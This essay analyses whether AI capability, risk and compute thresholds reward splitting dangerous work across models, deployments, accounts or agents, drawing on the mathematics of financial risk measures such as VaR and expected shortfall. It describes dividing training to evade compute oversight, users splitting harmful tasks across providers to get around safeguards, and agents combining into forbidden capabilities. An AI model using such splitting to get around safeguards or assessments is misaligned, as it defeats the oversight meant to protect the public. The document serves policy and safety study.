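# Do AI capability thresholds reward splitting dangerous work across models or deployments?

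## What AI thresholds are and how work can be split beneath them

AI companies and governments set thresholds, which are levels of some measured quantity at which extra safety duties begin. Once a model passes a threshold, its developer may have to run more tests, add protections against misuse, notify a regulator or hold the model back. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three quantities on which thresholds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can be set: what a model can do, how much risk it creates, and how much computing power the developer used to train it.

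A threshold usually applies to a single model, though it can apply to a product, a customer account, a data centre or a whole company. If the people applying it assess each model or release on its own, someone could divide dangerous work so that every part stays below the threshold, even though the whole would have crossed it.

### Capability, estimated risk and compute

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has one for chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, Anthropic plans to maintain protections that include classifiers (automatic filters that screen the model's inputs and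 outputs), access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and security measures. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report released with the model, Anthropic judged that the model had reached this threshold. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the next higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons.

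Other companies use similar thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies.

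A risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The nearest current example is probably OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and, if it exceeds acceptable levels, does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce the risk. The decision still rests partly on capability, because the tiers that OpenAI consults mostly describe what a model can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also mixes risk and capability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers compare their risk estimates with criteria they set in advance and are supposed to release a model only when every systemic risk is acceptable. Each developer chooses its own acceptable level.

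Koessler and colleagues think thresholds should in principle be based on risk, since harm is what everyone wants to limit, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Compute thresholds are much simpler. They measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places additional obligations on the model's provider. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before the model exists, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check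 it. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because it leaves out how people distribute and use the finished model, and because better algorithms keep changing how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce. Koessler and colleagues therefore want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

### The assessed unit

The assessed unit is the thing to which a threshold applies. It is easy to overlook in AI policy, where most people assume it is the model. Older industries tend to state the unit in the threshold, as in two examples from Koessler and colleagues. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. Both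 figures limit the risk per unit, not the total. If an airline doubles its flying hours, its expected number of such failures also doubles, but every aircraft still complies.

A definition of harm can also set the unit over which harm is counted. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses if they arise from a single incident. Ten incidents costing $200 million each would total $2 billion, but none would reach $1 billion on its own.

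Whether a threshold has been met can depend on whether it is applied to a model or a company, as a recent case at Anthropic shows. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met this threshold. The next day, it wrote in a securities filing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents and concludes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

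The two judgements also differ in time, which makes the case less clean than it looks. Anthropic based the company-level judgement on what it expects from future models, and explicitly not on observations of current ones. The unit still matters, because a doubled pace of progress is a property of a research programme over a period, not of a single model. METR (2026) kept the two apart by publishing observations on Mythos 5.2 and referring readers to a separate assessment of the whole company for the broader picture. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected Anthropic's decision about the model, but cited a company-wide figure, METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times. Because that estimate is so close to the doubling threshold, the choice of unit can determine the outcome.

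Applying a threshold to a whole company covers more of what that company does, but the company is not always the better unit. According to *The California Report*, thresholds based on the properties of developers may miss some that matter, because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did.

### Two units at 0.6

If the limit is 1, two units that each measure 0.6 both pass, although together they measure 1.2, which would fail. More generally, if a limit L applies separately to each of n units, their total can come close to n × L, and the person who has to comply often chooses n.

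This assumes that the quantities add up, and for the three kinds of threshold that assumption holds to very different degrees.

Compute can be added across training runs. Two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP total 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. But the total matters only if both runs contribute to a common result. For example, a translation model and a weather model do not become dangerous together just because their combined compute exceeds the threshold.

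Probabilities add only roughly, and sometimes not at all. Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, and a company has two deployments at 0.6% each. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.994 × 0.994), or about 1.196%, which is over the limit. If both deployments would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is still 0.6%, though the disaster might do twice as much damage. A subadditive measure, one that never gives a whole a higher value than the sum of its parts' values, does not guarantee that the pair stays under the limit, because it can still give the pair a value of 1.2.

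Capability is the hardest of the three. "Significantly help" is a description, and there is no agreed way to measure 0.6 of it. Two models with the same knowledge may be no more useful together than either one alone, but if they have different gaps, each may supply what the other lacks, and the pair could then do something that neither could do at all on its own. So for capability, the example of 0.6 plus 0.6 is an analogy, and only experiments can show how well it holds.

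### Who splits what, and who gains

Splitting means dividing capability, training or a task among several assessed units, whether or not the aim is to avoid a threshold. Its four forms differ in who does the dividing and who benefits.

A developer can divide training to avoid the cost, delay and scrutiny that come with crossing a compute threshold. One way is to train several smaller models instead of a large one and combine them afterwards, so that each has its own, lower compute count. Another is to train one large model in several places. This doesn't reduce the model's total compute, so a rule that counts the total for each finished model still covers it, though the authorities would have to find out. It does get around a rule that counts compute by data centre or cloud customer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among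 cloud providers to avoid oversight. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a related problem for governments that might one day want to restrain AI development. If training methods improve enough, a developer could produce a catastrophically dangerous model using computing clusters that are each individually permitted. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size, but tracking would then be more difficult and more intrusive.

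Developers can also divide deployments or access by offering a model through several products, or to several groups of customers under different safeguards. This matters for capability and risk thresholds. If a company judged each release separately, a version with strong filters or a small audience could look acceptable even if the underlying model would not. The developer would then be able to release the model earlier or more widely, with fewer protections.

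Separate releases are common, though, and they need not weaken an assessment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations apply for access to it. For the previous version of the pair, Anthropic assessed overall risk by testing the less restricted Mythos, so dividing access did not lower the capability finding for either product.

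Users can also divide a task among models or accounts so that no company sees all of it, and so get help that a single provider would have refused. The developer gains nothing and may well be a victim, since it has complied with its own threshold but its safeguards protect less than it believed. Splitting can weaken both the capability threshold, which depends on a judgement about how much one model adds to what a person can already do, and any limit on the activity of one account. For its chemical and biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry argue strongly that individual users and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. It is sensible to assess the risk by person or team, but a developer normally sees only its own accounts, and a person may have others elsewhere.

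The remaining form of splitting can arise without anyone planning it or trying to avoid a rule. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Groups of agents share work much as employees do, because it is faster or because one agent has access that another lacks. A capability threshold can still fail if testers examined only one agent and the group can do more. Compute thresholds don't count this work at all, however many agents run or for how long. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing regime attaches its obligations to training compute and none to inference, which is the computing done when a finished model runs.

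### Incentive and behaviour

Whether a rule rewards splitting work is easy to confuse with whether anybody splits work for that reason.

Whether splitting work is worthwhile depends on the rule and on costs. Let D be the cost of the duties a developer avoids by staying below the threshold, S the extra cost of working in pieces (weaker models, slower training, more coordination), and P the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the size of the punishment. Splitting is worthwhile when D is greater than S + P. Even if a threshold looks easy to avoid, developers may have no reason to split work if S is large, as it could be if several small models are a poor substitute for a big one. Technical progress can also lower S while the rule stays the same. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that training methods that need little communication between sites make compute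 structuring significantly more feasible, but that it remains uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt it.

Whether people split work to take advantage of a threshold depends partly on their motives, which are harder to observe than the splitting itself. Agents that share a task are splitting work in the sense used here, whether or not any rule applies to them, and a company with two versions of a product may simply have two kinds of customer. A rule could also reward splitting for years before anyone took advantage of it. Koessler and colleagues warn about a related incentive, that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Their warning is a reason to look for such behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

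The kinds of evidence differ in how well they answer these questions. A mathematical proof can show whether a given way of measuring risk favours division, on stated assumptions, but not what companies intend. The text of a law or company policy shows which units count together, but not how officials or staff apply it in doubtful cases. Experiments can establish whether several models together do something dangerous that none does alone, and how cheaply, which bears on S. Reports from real use can show that people or agents have divided harmful work, but they cover only what someone detected and chose to publish, and they seldom reveal whether a threshold was the reason. Tax, banking and the storage of hazardous materials have the longest records of people responding to thresholds. These records are the best evidence on motive, but they concern amounts of money or tonnes of material, which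 are much easier to add up than a model's abilities.

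## What the mathematics of risk measures proves about splitting

Supervisors require banks and insurers to hold capital, which is money that can absorb losses, and to hold more of it when they take more risk. To set the amount, a supervisor needs a risk measure, which turns an uncertain loss into one number. The supervisor can measure a firm as a whole, or measure each trading desk and subsidiary separately and add up the results. If the second method gives a lower total, a firm can reduce its required capital by dividing its business, even though its possible losses are the same. Since the late 1990s, mathematicians have worked out which measures allow this reduction and how large it can be.

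### The coherence axioms

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath began by asking which financial positions a supervisor should accept. A position is anything whose future gain or loss is uncertain, such as a portfolio of shares. The acceptance set, A, contains every position that the supervisor would allow without asking for more capital. The risk of any other position is the smallest amount of cash that would make it acceptable. If X is the loss, with gains counted as negative losses, then

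ρ(X) = the smallest m for which X − m belongs to A.

A position with a risk of 30 therefore needs 30 of extra capital.

Artzner and colleagues required the acceptance set to include every position that cannot lose money and exclude every position that is certain to lose it. They also required any mixture of two acceptable positions, such as half of each, to be acceptable, along with any positive multiple of an acceptable position. The sum of two acceptable positions is therefore acceptable, because it is twice the half-and-half mixture.

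The same ideas, expressed as properties of the measure ρ, give four axioms. A risk measure that satisfies all four is coherent. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, write them for losses as follows:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A position that never loses more than another is not riskier.
- Translation invariance (also cash-invariance): ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. A certain extra loss of 10 raises the risk by 10, and 10 in cash lowers it by 10.
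- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any positive number λ. Twice the position has twice the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Two positions together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

The axiom of subadditivity determines whether splitting can reduce total measured risk. Artzner and colleagues summarised it as the principle that a merger does not create extra risk, and they gave practical reasons for it. An exchange requires traders to pay a deposit, called margin, based on the measured risk of each account. If the measure isn't subadditive, a trader who wants to hold both X and Y can pay less margin by putting each position in a separate account. Similarly, a firm under a capital rule might break up into separately incorporated affiliates to reduce the capital it must hold.

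They also had a reason for requiring subadditivity that was unrelated to avoidance. Suppose a firm has 100 of capital for two trading desks. If its risk measure is subadditive, it can give the desks limits of 60 and 40, let them work independently, and know that their joint risk is at most 100. Without subadditivity, their joint risk could exceed 100 even if both desks stayed within their limits.

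Critics reply that mergers sometimes create risk, but the arguments about accounts and affiliates don't depend on whether they do. Those arguments concern what a trader or firm will do if the combined charge for the parts is lower than the charge for the whole.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a position will not exceed with a chosen probability. At the 95% level,

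VaR(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ 0.95.

Solvency II, the European insurance regulation, uses VaR at 99.5% over one year. The aim is that an insurer should face ruin no more than once in 200 years (Weber 2017, *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*).

VaR is not subadditive. For example, a company runs two independent systems, each with a 4% chance per year of causing a loss of 100. Each system has a 96% chance of causing no loss, which is above 95%, so its 95% VaR is 0. The chance that neither system causes a loss is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which is below 95%. Both cause losses in only 0.16% of years, so the total loss is at most 100 with probability 99.84%. The VaR of the pair is therefore 100, although the separate VaRs add up to 0.

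The acceptance set, meaning the positions a supervisor accepts, shows the cause. Under VaR at 95%, it contains every position with at most a 5% chance of a loss. Each system has a 4% chance and is accepted, but the pair has a 7.84% chance and is rejected.

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Embrechts and colleagues define it as the average of the VaRs across that tail. If VaR_γ is the loss that the position exceeds with probability at most γ, then at the 95% level

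ES(X) = (1 / 0.05) × ∫ VaR_γ(X) dγ, with γ running from 0 to 0.05.

For one system, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 4% in which it loses 100 and 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% in which both fail and 4.84% in which one fails, so the average loss is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2. Dividing the two systems between separately measured subsidiaries would therefore raise a company's required capital from 103.2 to 160, or 80 for each system.

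ES is subadditive in general. It is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, so no other 5% of outcomes has a higher average loss. Over the 5% of outcomes that are worst for a pair of systems, the pair's average loss is the sum of the two systems' average losses. Neither system's average can exceed its own ES, so the pair's ES is at most the sum of the two systems' ES.

However, Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out that the usual definitions of ES agree when losses vary continuously but can differ when losses are discrete, as they are here, and that ES can then lose its coherence. One such definition is the average of all losses at least as large as VaR. For a single system, VaR is 0, so the average includes every outcome and equals 4. For the pair, VaR is 100, and the average of the losses that reach it is about 102. The total is therefore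 8 when the systems are measured separately and about 102 when they are measured together, so this definition rewards splitting almost as much as VaR does.

The fault is that outcomes at or above VaR can have a combined probability of more than 5%. The paper *Expected Shortfall* gives a definition that subtracts the excess. For the pair, losses of 100 or more have a probability of 7.84% and contribute 8 to the expected loss. The excess probability is 2.84%, and multiplying it by the loss of 100 gives a correction of 2.84. Subtracting that from 8 leaves 5.16, and dividing by 0.05 gives 103.2 again.

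### Cutting a risk by scenario

In the example, two systems happen to fall just below the limit. Galichon (2021), in *The VaR at Risk*, proves that a firm can produce the same effect deliberately by splitting any bounded loss until its required capital is zero.

In Galichon's model, a firm faces a total loss X somewhere between 0 and a maximum M. Each desk must hold capital equal to its VaR, and the firm's requirement is the sum. The managers choose how many desks to have and which losses each one bears, as long as the desks' losses always add up to X and no desk has a negative VaR. Assume for now that the loss varies continuously, so that no single value has a positive probability. At the 95% level, the proof goes as follows:

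1. Divide the range from 0 to M into bands, each narrow enough that the loss has less than a 5% chance of falling in it. Twenty-one bands of equal probability are enough.
2. Set up one desk for each band. A desk pays the entire loss if the loss falls in its band, and otherwise pays nothing.
3. The loss always falls in exactly one band, so exactly one desk pays, and it pays everything. The desks' losses therefore add up to X.
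4. Each desk has less than a 5% chance of paying anything, so each has a VaR of 0. The firm's required capital is 0.

Each desk's chance of loss must be below 5% because Galichon defines VaR with a strict inequality. The definition given earlier would allow exactly 5%.

A desk's obligation in this scheme is close to a digital option, a contract that pays only if some quantity lands in a given range. Galichon notes that a firm could approximate the obligation with ordinary options, but calls the scheme far too stylised to explain anything that happened in the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008.

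If a loss can take only one value, a firm cannot divide it into bands and has to split the risk another way. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of losing exactly 100. Because that chance is above 5%, the firm's 95% VaR is 100. Galichon's solution is a lottery in which one affiliate, picked at random, pays the whole loss if it occurs. With five affiliates, each has a 4% chance of paying 100, so each has a VaR of 0. The firm no longer has to hold any capital, but one of its affiliates still has to pay 100 in one year out of five, on average. If the firm can distinguish five equally likely causes of the loss, it can assign one to each affiliate instead of using a lottery.

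Under ES, the same split raises the total capital required. The undivided risk has an ES of 100, because the loss is 100 throughout the worst 5% of outcomes. Each affiliate has a 4% chance of losing 100, so its ES is 80, as in the earlier example, and the total for all five is 400. The total is higher after the split because each affiliate needs capital for its own worst years, even though no two affiliates ever have to pay in the same year.

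How the firm divides the risk matters as much as the number of pieces. If each of the five affiliates instead took a fifth of every loss, each would have a 20% chance of losing 20. Each would have a VaR of 20, and the total would still be 100. Losses that rise and fall together in this way are comonotonic, and Galichon describes them as the regulator's best case because their VaRs add up. A firm can lower its total VaR only if its parts pay in different circumstances.

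| Risk and division | VaR of the whole | Sum of the parts' VaRs | ES of the whole | Sum of the parts' ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent systems, each with a 4% chance of losing 100 | 100 | 0 | 103.2 | 160 |
| A 20% chance of losing 100, cut by scenario among five affiliates | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| The same risk, with each affiliate taking a fifth of every loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

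### How much splitting can save

Required capital cannot fall below zero in Galichon's model, because no desk may have a negative VaR. Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, drops this condition and compares ρ(X), the requirement for an undivided risk, with Ψ(X), the lowest total that a firm can reach or approach by dividing the risk in any way among any number of units. The difference, ρ(X) − Ψ(X), is the regulatory arbitrage. Wang sorts risk measures into four classes:

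- free of regulatory arbitrage, if the saving is zero for every risk;
- limited, if the saving is finite for every risk;
- unlimited, if the saving is infinite for at least one risk;
- infinite, if the saving is infinite for every risk.

A risk measure is free of regulatory arbitrage exactly when it is subadditive. Expected shortfall (ES) is subadditive, so it belongs to the first class. Wang proves that value at risk (VaR) belongs to the last class.

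Side bets between affiliates can produce an infinite saving, even for a firm that needs only 100 of capital to begin with. Suppose 25 affiliates draw lots each year. The loser pays 24, and each of the others receives 1. The bets cancel out, so the group's real risk doesn't change. But each affiliate has only a 4% chance of having to pay, which is too small to affect its VaR, so it appears to have a safe gain of 1. Its VaR is −1, and the total for the group is −25. If the affiliates multiply the stakes by a thousand, the total becomes −25,000, which the group can set against the capital requirement for any genuine risk.

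Weber obtains similar results but considers them less relevant in practice than a reduction to zero. They require agreements under which affiliates can suffer arbitrarily large losses, which would be unrealistic if the affiliates' debts were limited.

Some measures fall between these extremes. They are convex, which means that the risk of a weighted average of losses is never higher than the weighted average of their risks, but they are not positively homogeneous. One example is the entropic risk measure, the logarithm of the average value of e^X, where X is the loss. It gives large losses much more weight than small ones, so doubling a loss more than doubles its measured risk. Dividing a loss equally among units therefore reduces the total capital required, which it does not do under VaR. For a 50% chance of losing 3, a single unit needs about 2.36 in capital. Two units that each take half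 of the loss need 2.02 in total, three equal units need 1.86, and ten need 1.61. Adding units keeps lowering the total, but never below the average loss of 1.5.

*Risk sharing for capital requirements with multidimensional security markets* (2018) explains that, under measures of this kind, a firm usually has no reason to stop adding subsidiaries unless they cost something. The paper therefore adds a cost that grows without limit as the number of subsidiaries rises. Galichon suggests that a regulator could impose such a cost as a penalty on complexity, but does not say how large it should be. The penalty would raise S, the cost of working in pieces, which was compared earlier with the duties avoided.

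Wang proves that the saving is limited for every convex measure that depends only on the probabilities of different losses. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for a convex variant of ES. Wang also covers distortion risk measures, which are weighted averages of VaRs at different levels. For these, the saving is limited exactly when the measure never falls below the average loss. The saving is not limited for VaR, because VaR can fall below the average loss. For a 4% chance of losing 100, the average loss is 4 and the VaR is 0.

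In all these limited cases, Ψ is the largest coherent measure that never exceeds the original one. So if a supervisor chooses one of these measures and lets firms divide their risks freely, the firms will in effect face this weaker, coherent measure instead. Under the entropic measure, they will need capital only for the average loss, with no margin for a bad year.

### Tail probabilities add up

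Firms cannot create unlimited numbers of subsidiaries, and Galichon left open how far capital can fall when there is a cap on the number. Embrechts and colleagues found the answer. Let α be the probability that a VaR rule leaves in the tail, so that α is 5% at the 95% level. If n units share a risk X and have tail probabilities α₁ to αₙ that add up to less than 1, then

the lowest possible sum of VaRs = the VaR of X with tail probability α₁ + … + αₙ.

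Five affiliates with 5% tails have a combined tail of 25%, so together they need only as much capital as an undivided firm would need under a rule at the 75% level.

Each unit's loss exceeds its own VaR with probability at most αᵢ, so the probability that at least one does is at most α₁ + … + αₙ. If none does, the total loss is no greater than the sum of the VaRs. The sum of the VaRs therefore covers the total loss with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + … + αₙ), so it cannot be smaller than the VaR of the whole at that level.

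Embrechts and colleagues give a division that reaches this minimum. They rank the outcomes from worst to best. The first unit bears the whole loss in the worst α₁ of outcomes, the second bears it in the next-worst α₂, and so on, and the last unit bears it in all the remaining outcomes.

For example, suppose a firm's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so its VaR at 95% is 95. The firm sets up five affiliates, each of which pays the whole loss if it falls within a certain range. Four of the ranges are 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95 and 95 to 100. Each of these four affiliates has a 5% chance of paying, so its VaR is 0. The fifth affiliate covers losses up to 80. It has a 5% chance of paying more than 75, so its VaR is 75, which is also the group's total. With ten affiliates the total would be 50, and with twenty it would be 0.

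The formula also implies that a firm can eliminate its requirement by using enough units, n, that n × α is at least the chance of any loss. For the 20% risk, four affiliates with a 5% chance each would be just enough, and the fifth provides a margin.

When several units that use ES share a risk, by contrast, only the largest of their tail probabilities counts, not the sum. If five affiliates each use the worst 5%, their combined requirement is at best equal to the undivided firm's.

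Embrechts and colleagues derive both results from a single theorem about range value at risk, a family of measures that includes VaR and ES. Each measure in the family leaves out the worst fraction α of outcomes and averages the losses over the next β. When units share a risk, the α of the combined measure is the sum of their α values, and its β is the largest of their β values. VaR at 95% leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes, while ES leaves out none. The outcomes a measure leaves out therefore make it open to splitting, because each new unit can take on losses that will not count.

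The same division can arise without a head office to organise it. Embrechts and colleagues also model a market in which separate firms trade risks, and each tries to minimise its own capital requirement plus what it pays others. The division is an equilibrium in this market as long as the chance of a loss is not too high. If the combined tails cover every outcome with a loss, the price of passing on a risk falls to zero, because no firm will pay to get rid of a loss that doesn't count towards its requirement. The model assumes that firms care only about capital, which Embrechts and colleagues admit is simplistic. In a second version, where firms also care about their expected losses, the division has the same form under slightly stricter conditions.

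A firm that splits its risk to exploit VaR runs a danger, because it has to know the probabilities quite precisely. Suppose the firm with five affiliates believes that its chance of a loss is 20%, but the true figure is 26%. Each affiliate then has a 5.2% chance of losing 100, so its VaR is 100, and the group needs 500, five times as much as the undivided firm. Embrechts and colleagues prove that, for continuous risks, no optimal division is robust to small errors in the model of the total loss if any of the units uses VaR. But uncertainty about probabilities hardly prevents splitting, because a firm can choose a less efficient division that leaves more room for error. With ten affiliates, each would have a 2% chance of a loss, and the firm's true chance of a loss would have to exceed 50% before their VaRs rose above 0.

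Supervisors still use VaR despite these results, partly because it is easier to check. Wang explains that a supervisor can test a VaR forecast by counting how often losses exceed it, whereas ES has no equally simple test. Estimates of ES also depend heavily on what the firm's model assumes about rare, extreme losses. International banking supervisors nevertheless chose ES for market risk in their 2016 standards, partly to capture such losses better. In insurance, Solvency II uses VaR and the Swiss Solvency Test uses ES.

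### Consolidated capital and its limits

Weber extends the theory to a broader class of VaR-type measures, those whose value, for some positive α, doesn't depend on how bad the worst α of outcomes are. In Weber's model, a firm creates a network of legally separate companies, and a supervisor assesses each one on its own. The companies sign agreements on which of them bears the network's gains and losses in each situation. If the companies' values of α add up to at least 100%, they can reduce their total capital requirement to what it would be if the best possible outcome were certain.

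Solvency II leaves only 0.5% in the tail, so the full effect would take 200 companies. A smaller network can still weaken the rule. By the formula of Embrechts and colleagues, ten companies have a combined tail of 5%, so they are protected against all but the worst year in 20 rather than all but the worst year in 200.

These theorems show that suitable agreements exist in theory, but it is less clear that firms could write them. The payments in Weber's model depend on the network's own balance sheet, which its managers can influence. Weber leaves to future research the problem of replacing these payments with contracts based on traded securities, or at least on quantities that managers can't easily manipulate.

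The scheme depends on supervisors adding up separate requirements. It fails if they also calculate capital from a consolidated balance sheet, which treats the companies as a single firm and cancels out payments between them. In the example of the 20% risk, each of the five affiliates has a VaR of 0, but the consolidated group has a VaR of 100 however it splits the risk among them. A regulator might similarly assess all of a developer's AI models together.

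Solvency II essentially requires this calculation for corporate groups. Weber doubts this is enough, because a firm could place some companies outside the European Economic Area or give them several owners, so that the network doesn't legally count as a group. The market model of Embrechts and colleagues raises another problem, because independent firms that trade risks with each other have no common balance sheet to examine.

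The choice of risk measure affects how hard firms try to avoid consolidation. Under a coherent measure, the requirement for the group is never higher than the sum of the separate requirements, so a firm benefits from showing the supervisor everything it owns. VaR can reverse this incentive, and the supervisor then has to find connections the firm would prefer to hide.

Even under complete consolidation, creditors could go unpaid, because the companies in a group usually have limited liability and one company's creditors have no claim on the others. Suppose the group with five affiliates holds 100 of capital, as the consolidated calculation requires, but keeps it all in the first affiliate. If the third affiliate has to pay 100, the owners can let it go bankrupt, and its creditors lose their money while the first affiliate keeps the capital. Weber therefore argues that a group that calculates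 its capital as one firm should also be jointly liable for its debts.

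## Where the financial results fail to carry over to AI

A bank supervisor requires capital for every unit of measured risk, adds up the requirements, and accepts money as protection against losses. AI thresholds have none of these features. An AI threshold can therefore reward splitting dangerous work even when a theorem correctly rules out the reward for splitting in banking.

### No charge below the threshold

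A capital charge rises in step with the measured risk. Under a threshold T, a developer owes nothing until the measured risk passes T, and then owes the full cost of the duties, D. The charge for a risk of x is

c(x) = 0 if x ≤ T, and D if x > T.

This charge is not subadditive, whichever risk measure produces x. Two units at 0.6 × T each incur no charge, while one unit at 1.2 × T incurs a charge of D. Replacing value at risk (VaR) with expected shortfall (ES) changes x but does not remove the step in the charge.

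A threshold can even cancel the protection that ES gives in banking. When a firm divided a 20% chance of losing 100 among five affiliates, its total requirement under ES rose from 100 to 400, so no firm would want to split. But under a threshold of 90 per unit, the undivided firm would be over the limit at 100, while each affiliate would be under it at 80. Nobody would add the five figures together, so the total of 400 would not deter the split.

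Subadditivity does still limit the total. If each of n units has a risk of at most T, then

ρ(X₁ + … + Xₙ) ≤ ρ(X₁) + … + ρ(Xₙ) ≤ nT.

The first inequality follows from subadditivity and the second from the threshold. But the bound nT grows with the number of units, n. If the separate limits add up to a fixed total, as the limits of 60 and 40 for two trading desks did, the joint risk stays within that total however many units there are. A coherent measure therefore guards against splitting under a shared budget, which is one limit covering all of an actor's units together, but not under a fixed limit per unit.

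How close the total comes to nT depends on whether the units fail together. The systems in the table each have a 4% chance of losing 100. Each has an ES of 80 at the 95% level, so they all pass a threshold of 80.

| Number of systems | Upper limit on the total, nT | ES of the total if failures are independent | ES of the total if all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 160 | 103.2 | 160 |
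| 10 | 800 | about 213 | 800 |

AI systems may well be closer to the last column than most financial positions are. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve System, consider fleets of AI agents that all run on the same model. One bad update, or one method of getting past the model's safeguards, can affect every agent at once. In their simulation, a single agent needed a financial buffer of $2,245. The buffer per agent fell to $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 in a fleet with a shared model. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the simulation supports the mechanism but not the size of the effect.

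### Dangers that exist only in combination

If one trading desk loses X and another loses Y, the bank loses X + Y. The theorems about splitting all concern the measured risk of that sum. The harm from two AI systems may not add up this way, because someone who uses both may be able to do harm that neither makes possible alone.

Let h(G) be the danger from a group of systems G. For two systems, a and b,

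h({a, b}) = h({a}) + h({b}) + J(a, b),

where J is the joint term. It is positive if the systems fill each other's gaps and negative if they overlap. The financial theorems assume that it is zero.

An assessor who tests the two systems separately learns h({a}) and h({b}) but nothing about J. Suppose both systems measure 0.3. The pair might measure 0.3 if they provide the same knowledge, 0.6 if their dangers are unrelated, or 5 if each supplies what the other lacks. The separate test results are identical in all three cases, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the cases.

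A better risk measure doesn't help. If losses are uncertain, write the total as X + Y + Z, where Z is the loss that arises only from joint use. For a coherent measure,

ρ(X + Y + Z) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) + ρ(Z).

This is still true, but the assessor has no value for ρ(Z). Assigning Z to one of the systems might make the financial approach work, since the parts would again add up to the whole, but the assessor would already need to know about Z. The problem also grows quickly with the number of systems, because ten systems form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group could have its own joint term.

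*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses about the smallest possible example to prove that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. One agent has only capability u, the other has only v, and the single rule is that anyone with both can obtain the forbidden capability f. This failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every capability followed from a single other capability, one of the agents could already reach alone anything the pair could reach.

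Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on methods from the paper, so the paper's broader claims call for some caution. The theorem is easy to check, and Spera says that the example is deliberately simple and that security researchers have studied how permissions combine for decades. The theorem proves that separate checks cannot guarantee that a group is safe. Experiments are needed to show how often real models combine in this way.

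One response is to test groups of agents as well as individual ones, but Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give a reason to doubt that such testing could ever be complete. They treat an agent as a fixed language model connected to a general-purpose computer, and prove that no algorithm can always predict whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but it can take an impractical amount of computation. They also prove that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely in a group. These results rule out a general guarantee of safety, but testing the most worrying combinations may still be useful.

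Agents can also change how other agents behave. In a model by Nagaraj and Lee, each agent causes some harm of its own, plus a fraction λ of the average harm that the other agents cause. Let E be the average harm without this influence and L the average harm with it. Averaging over all the agents gives

L = E + λL, so L = E / (1 − λ).

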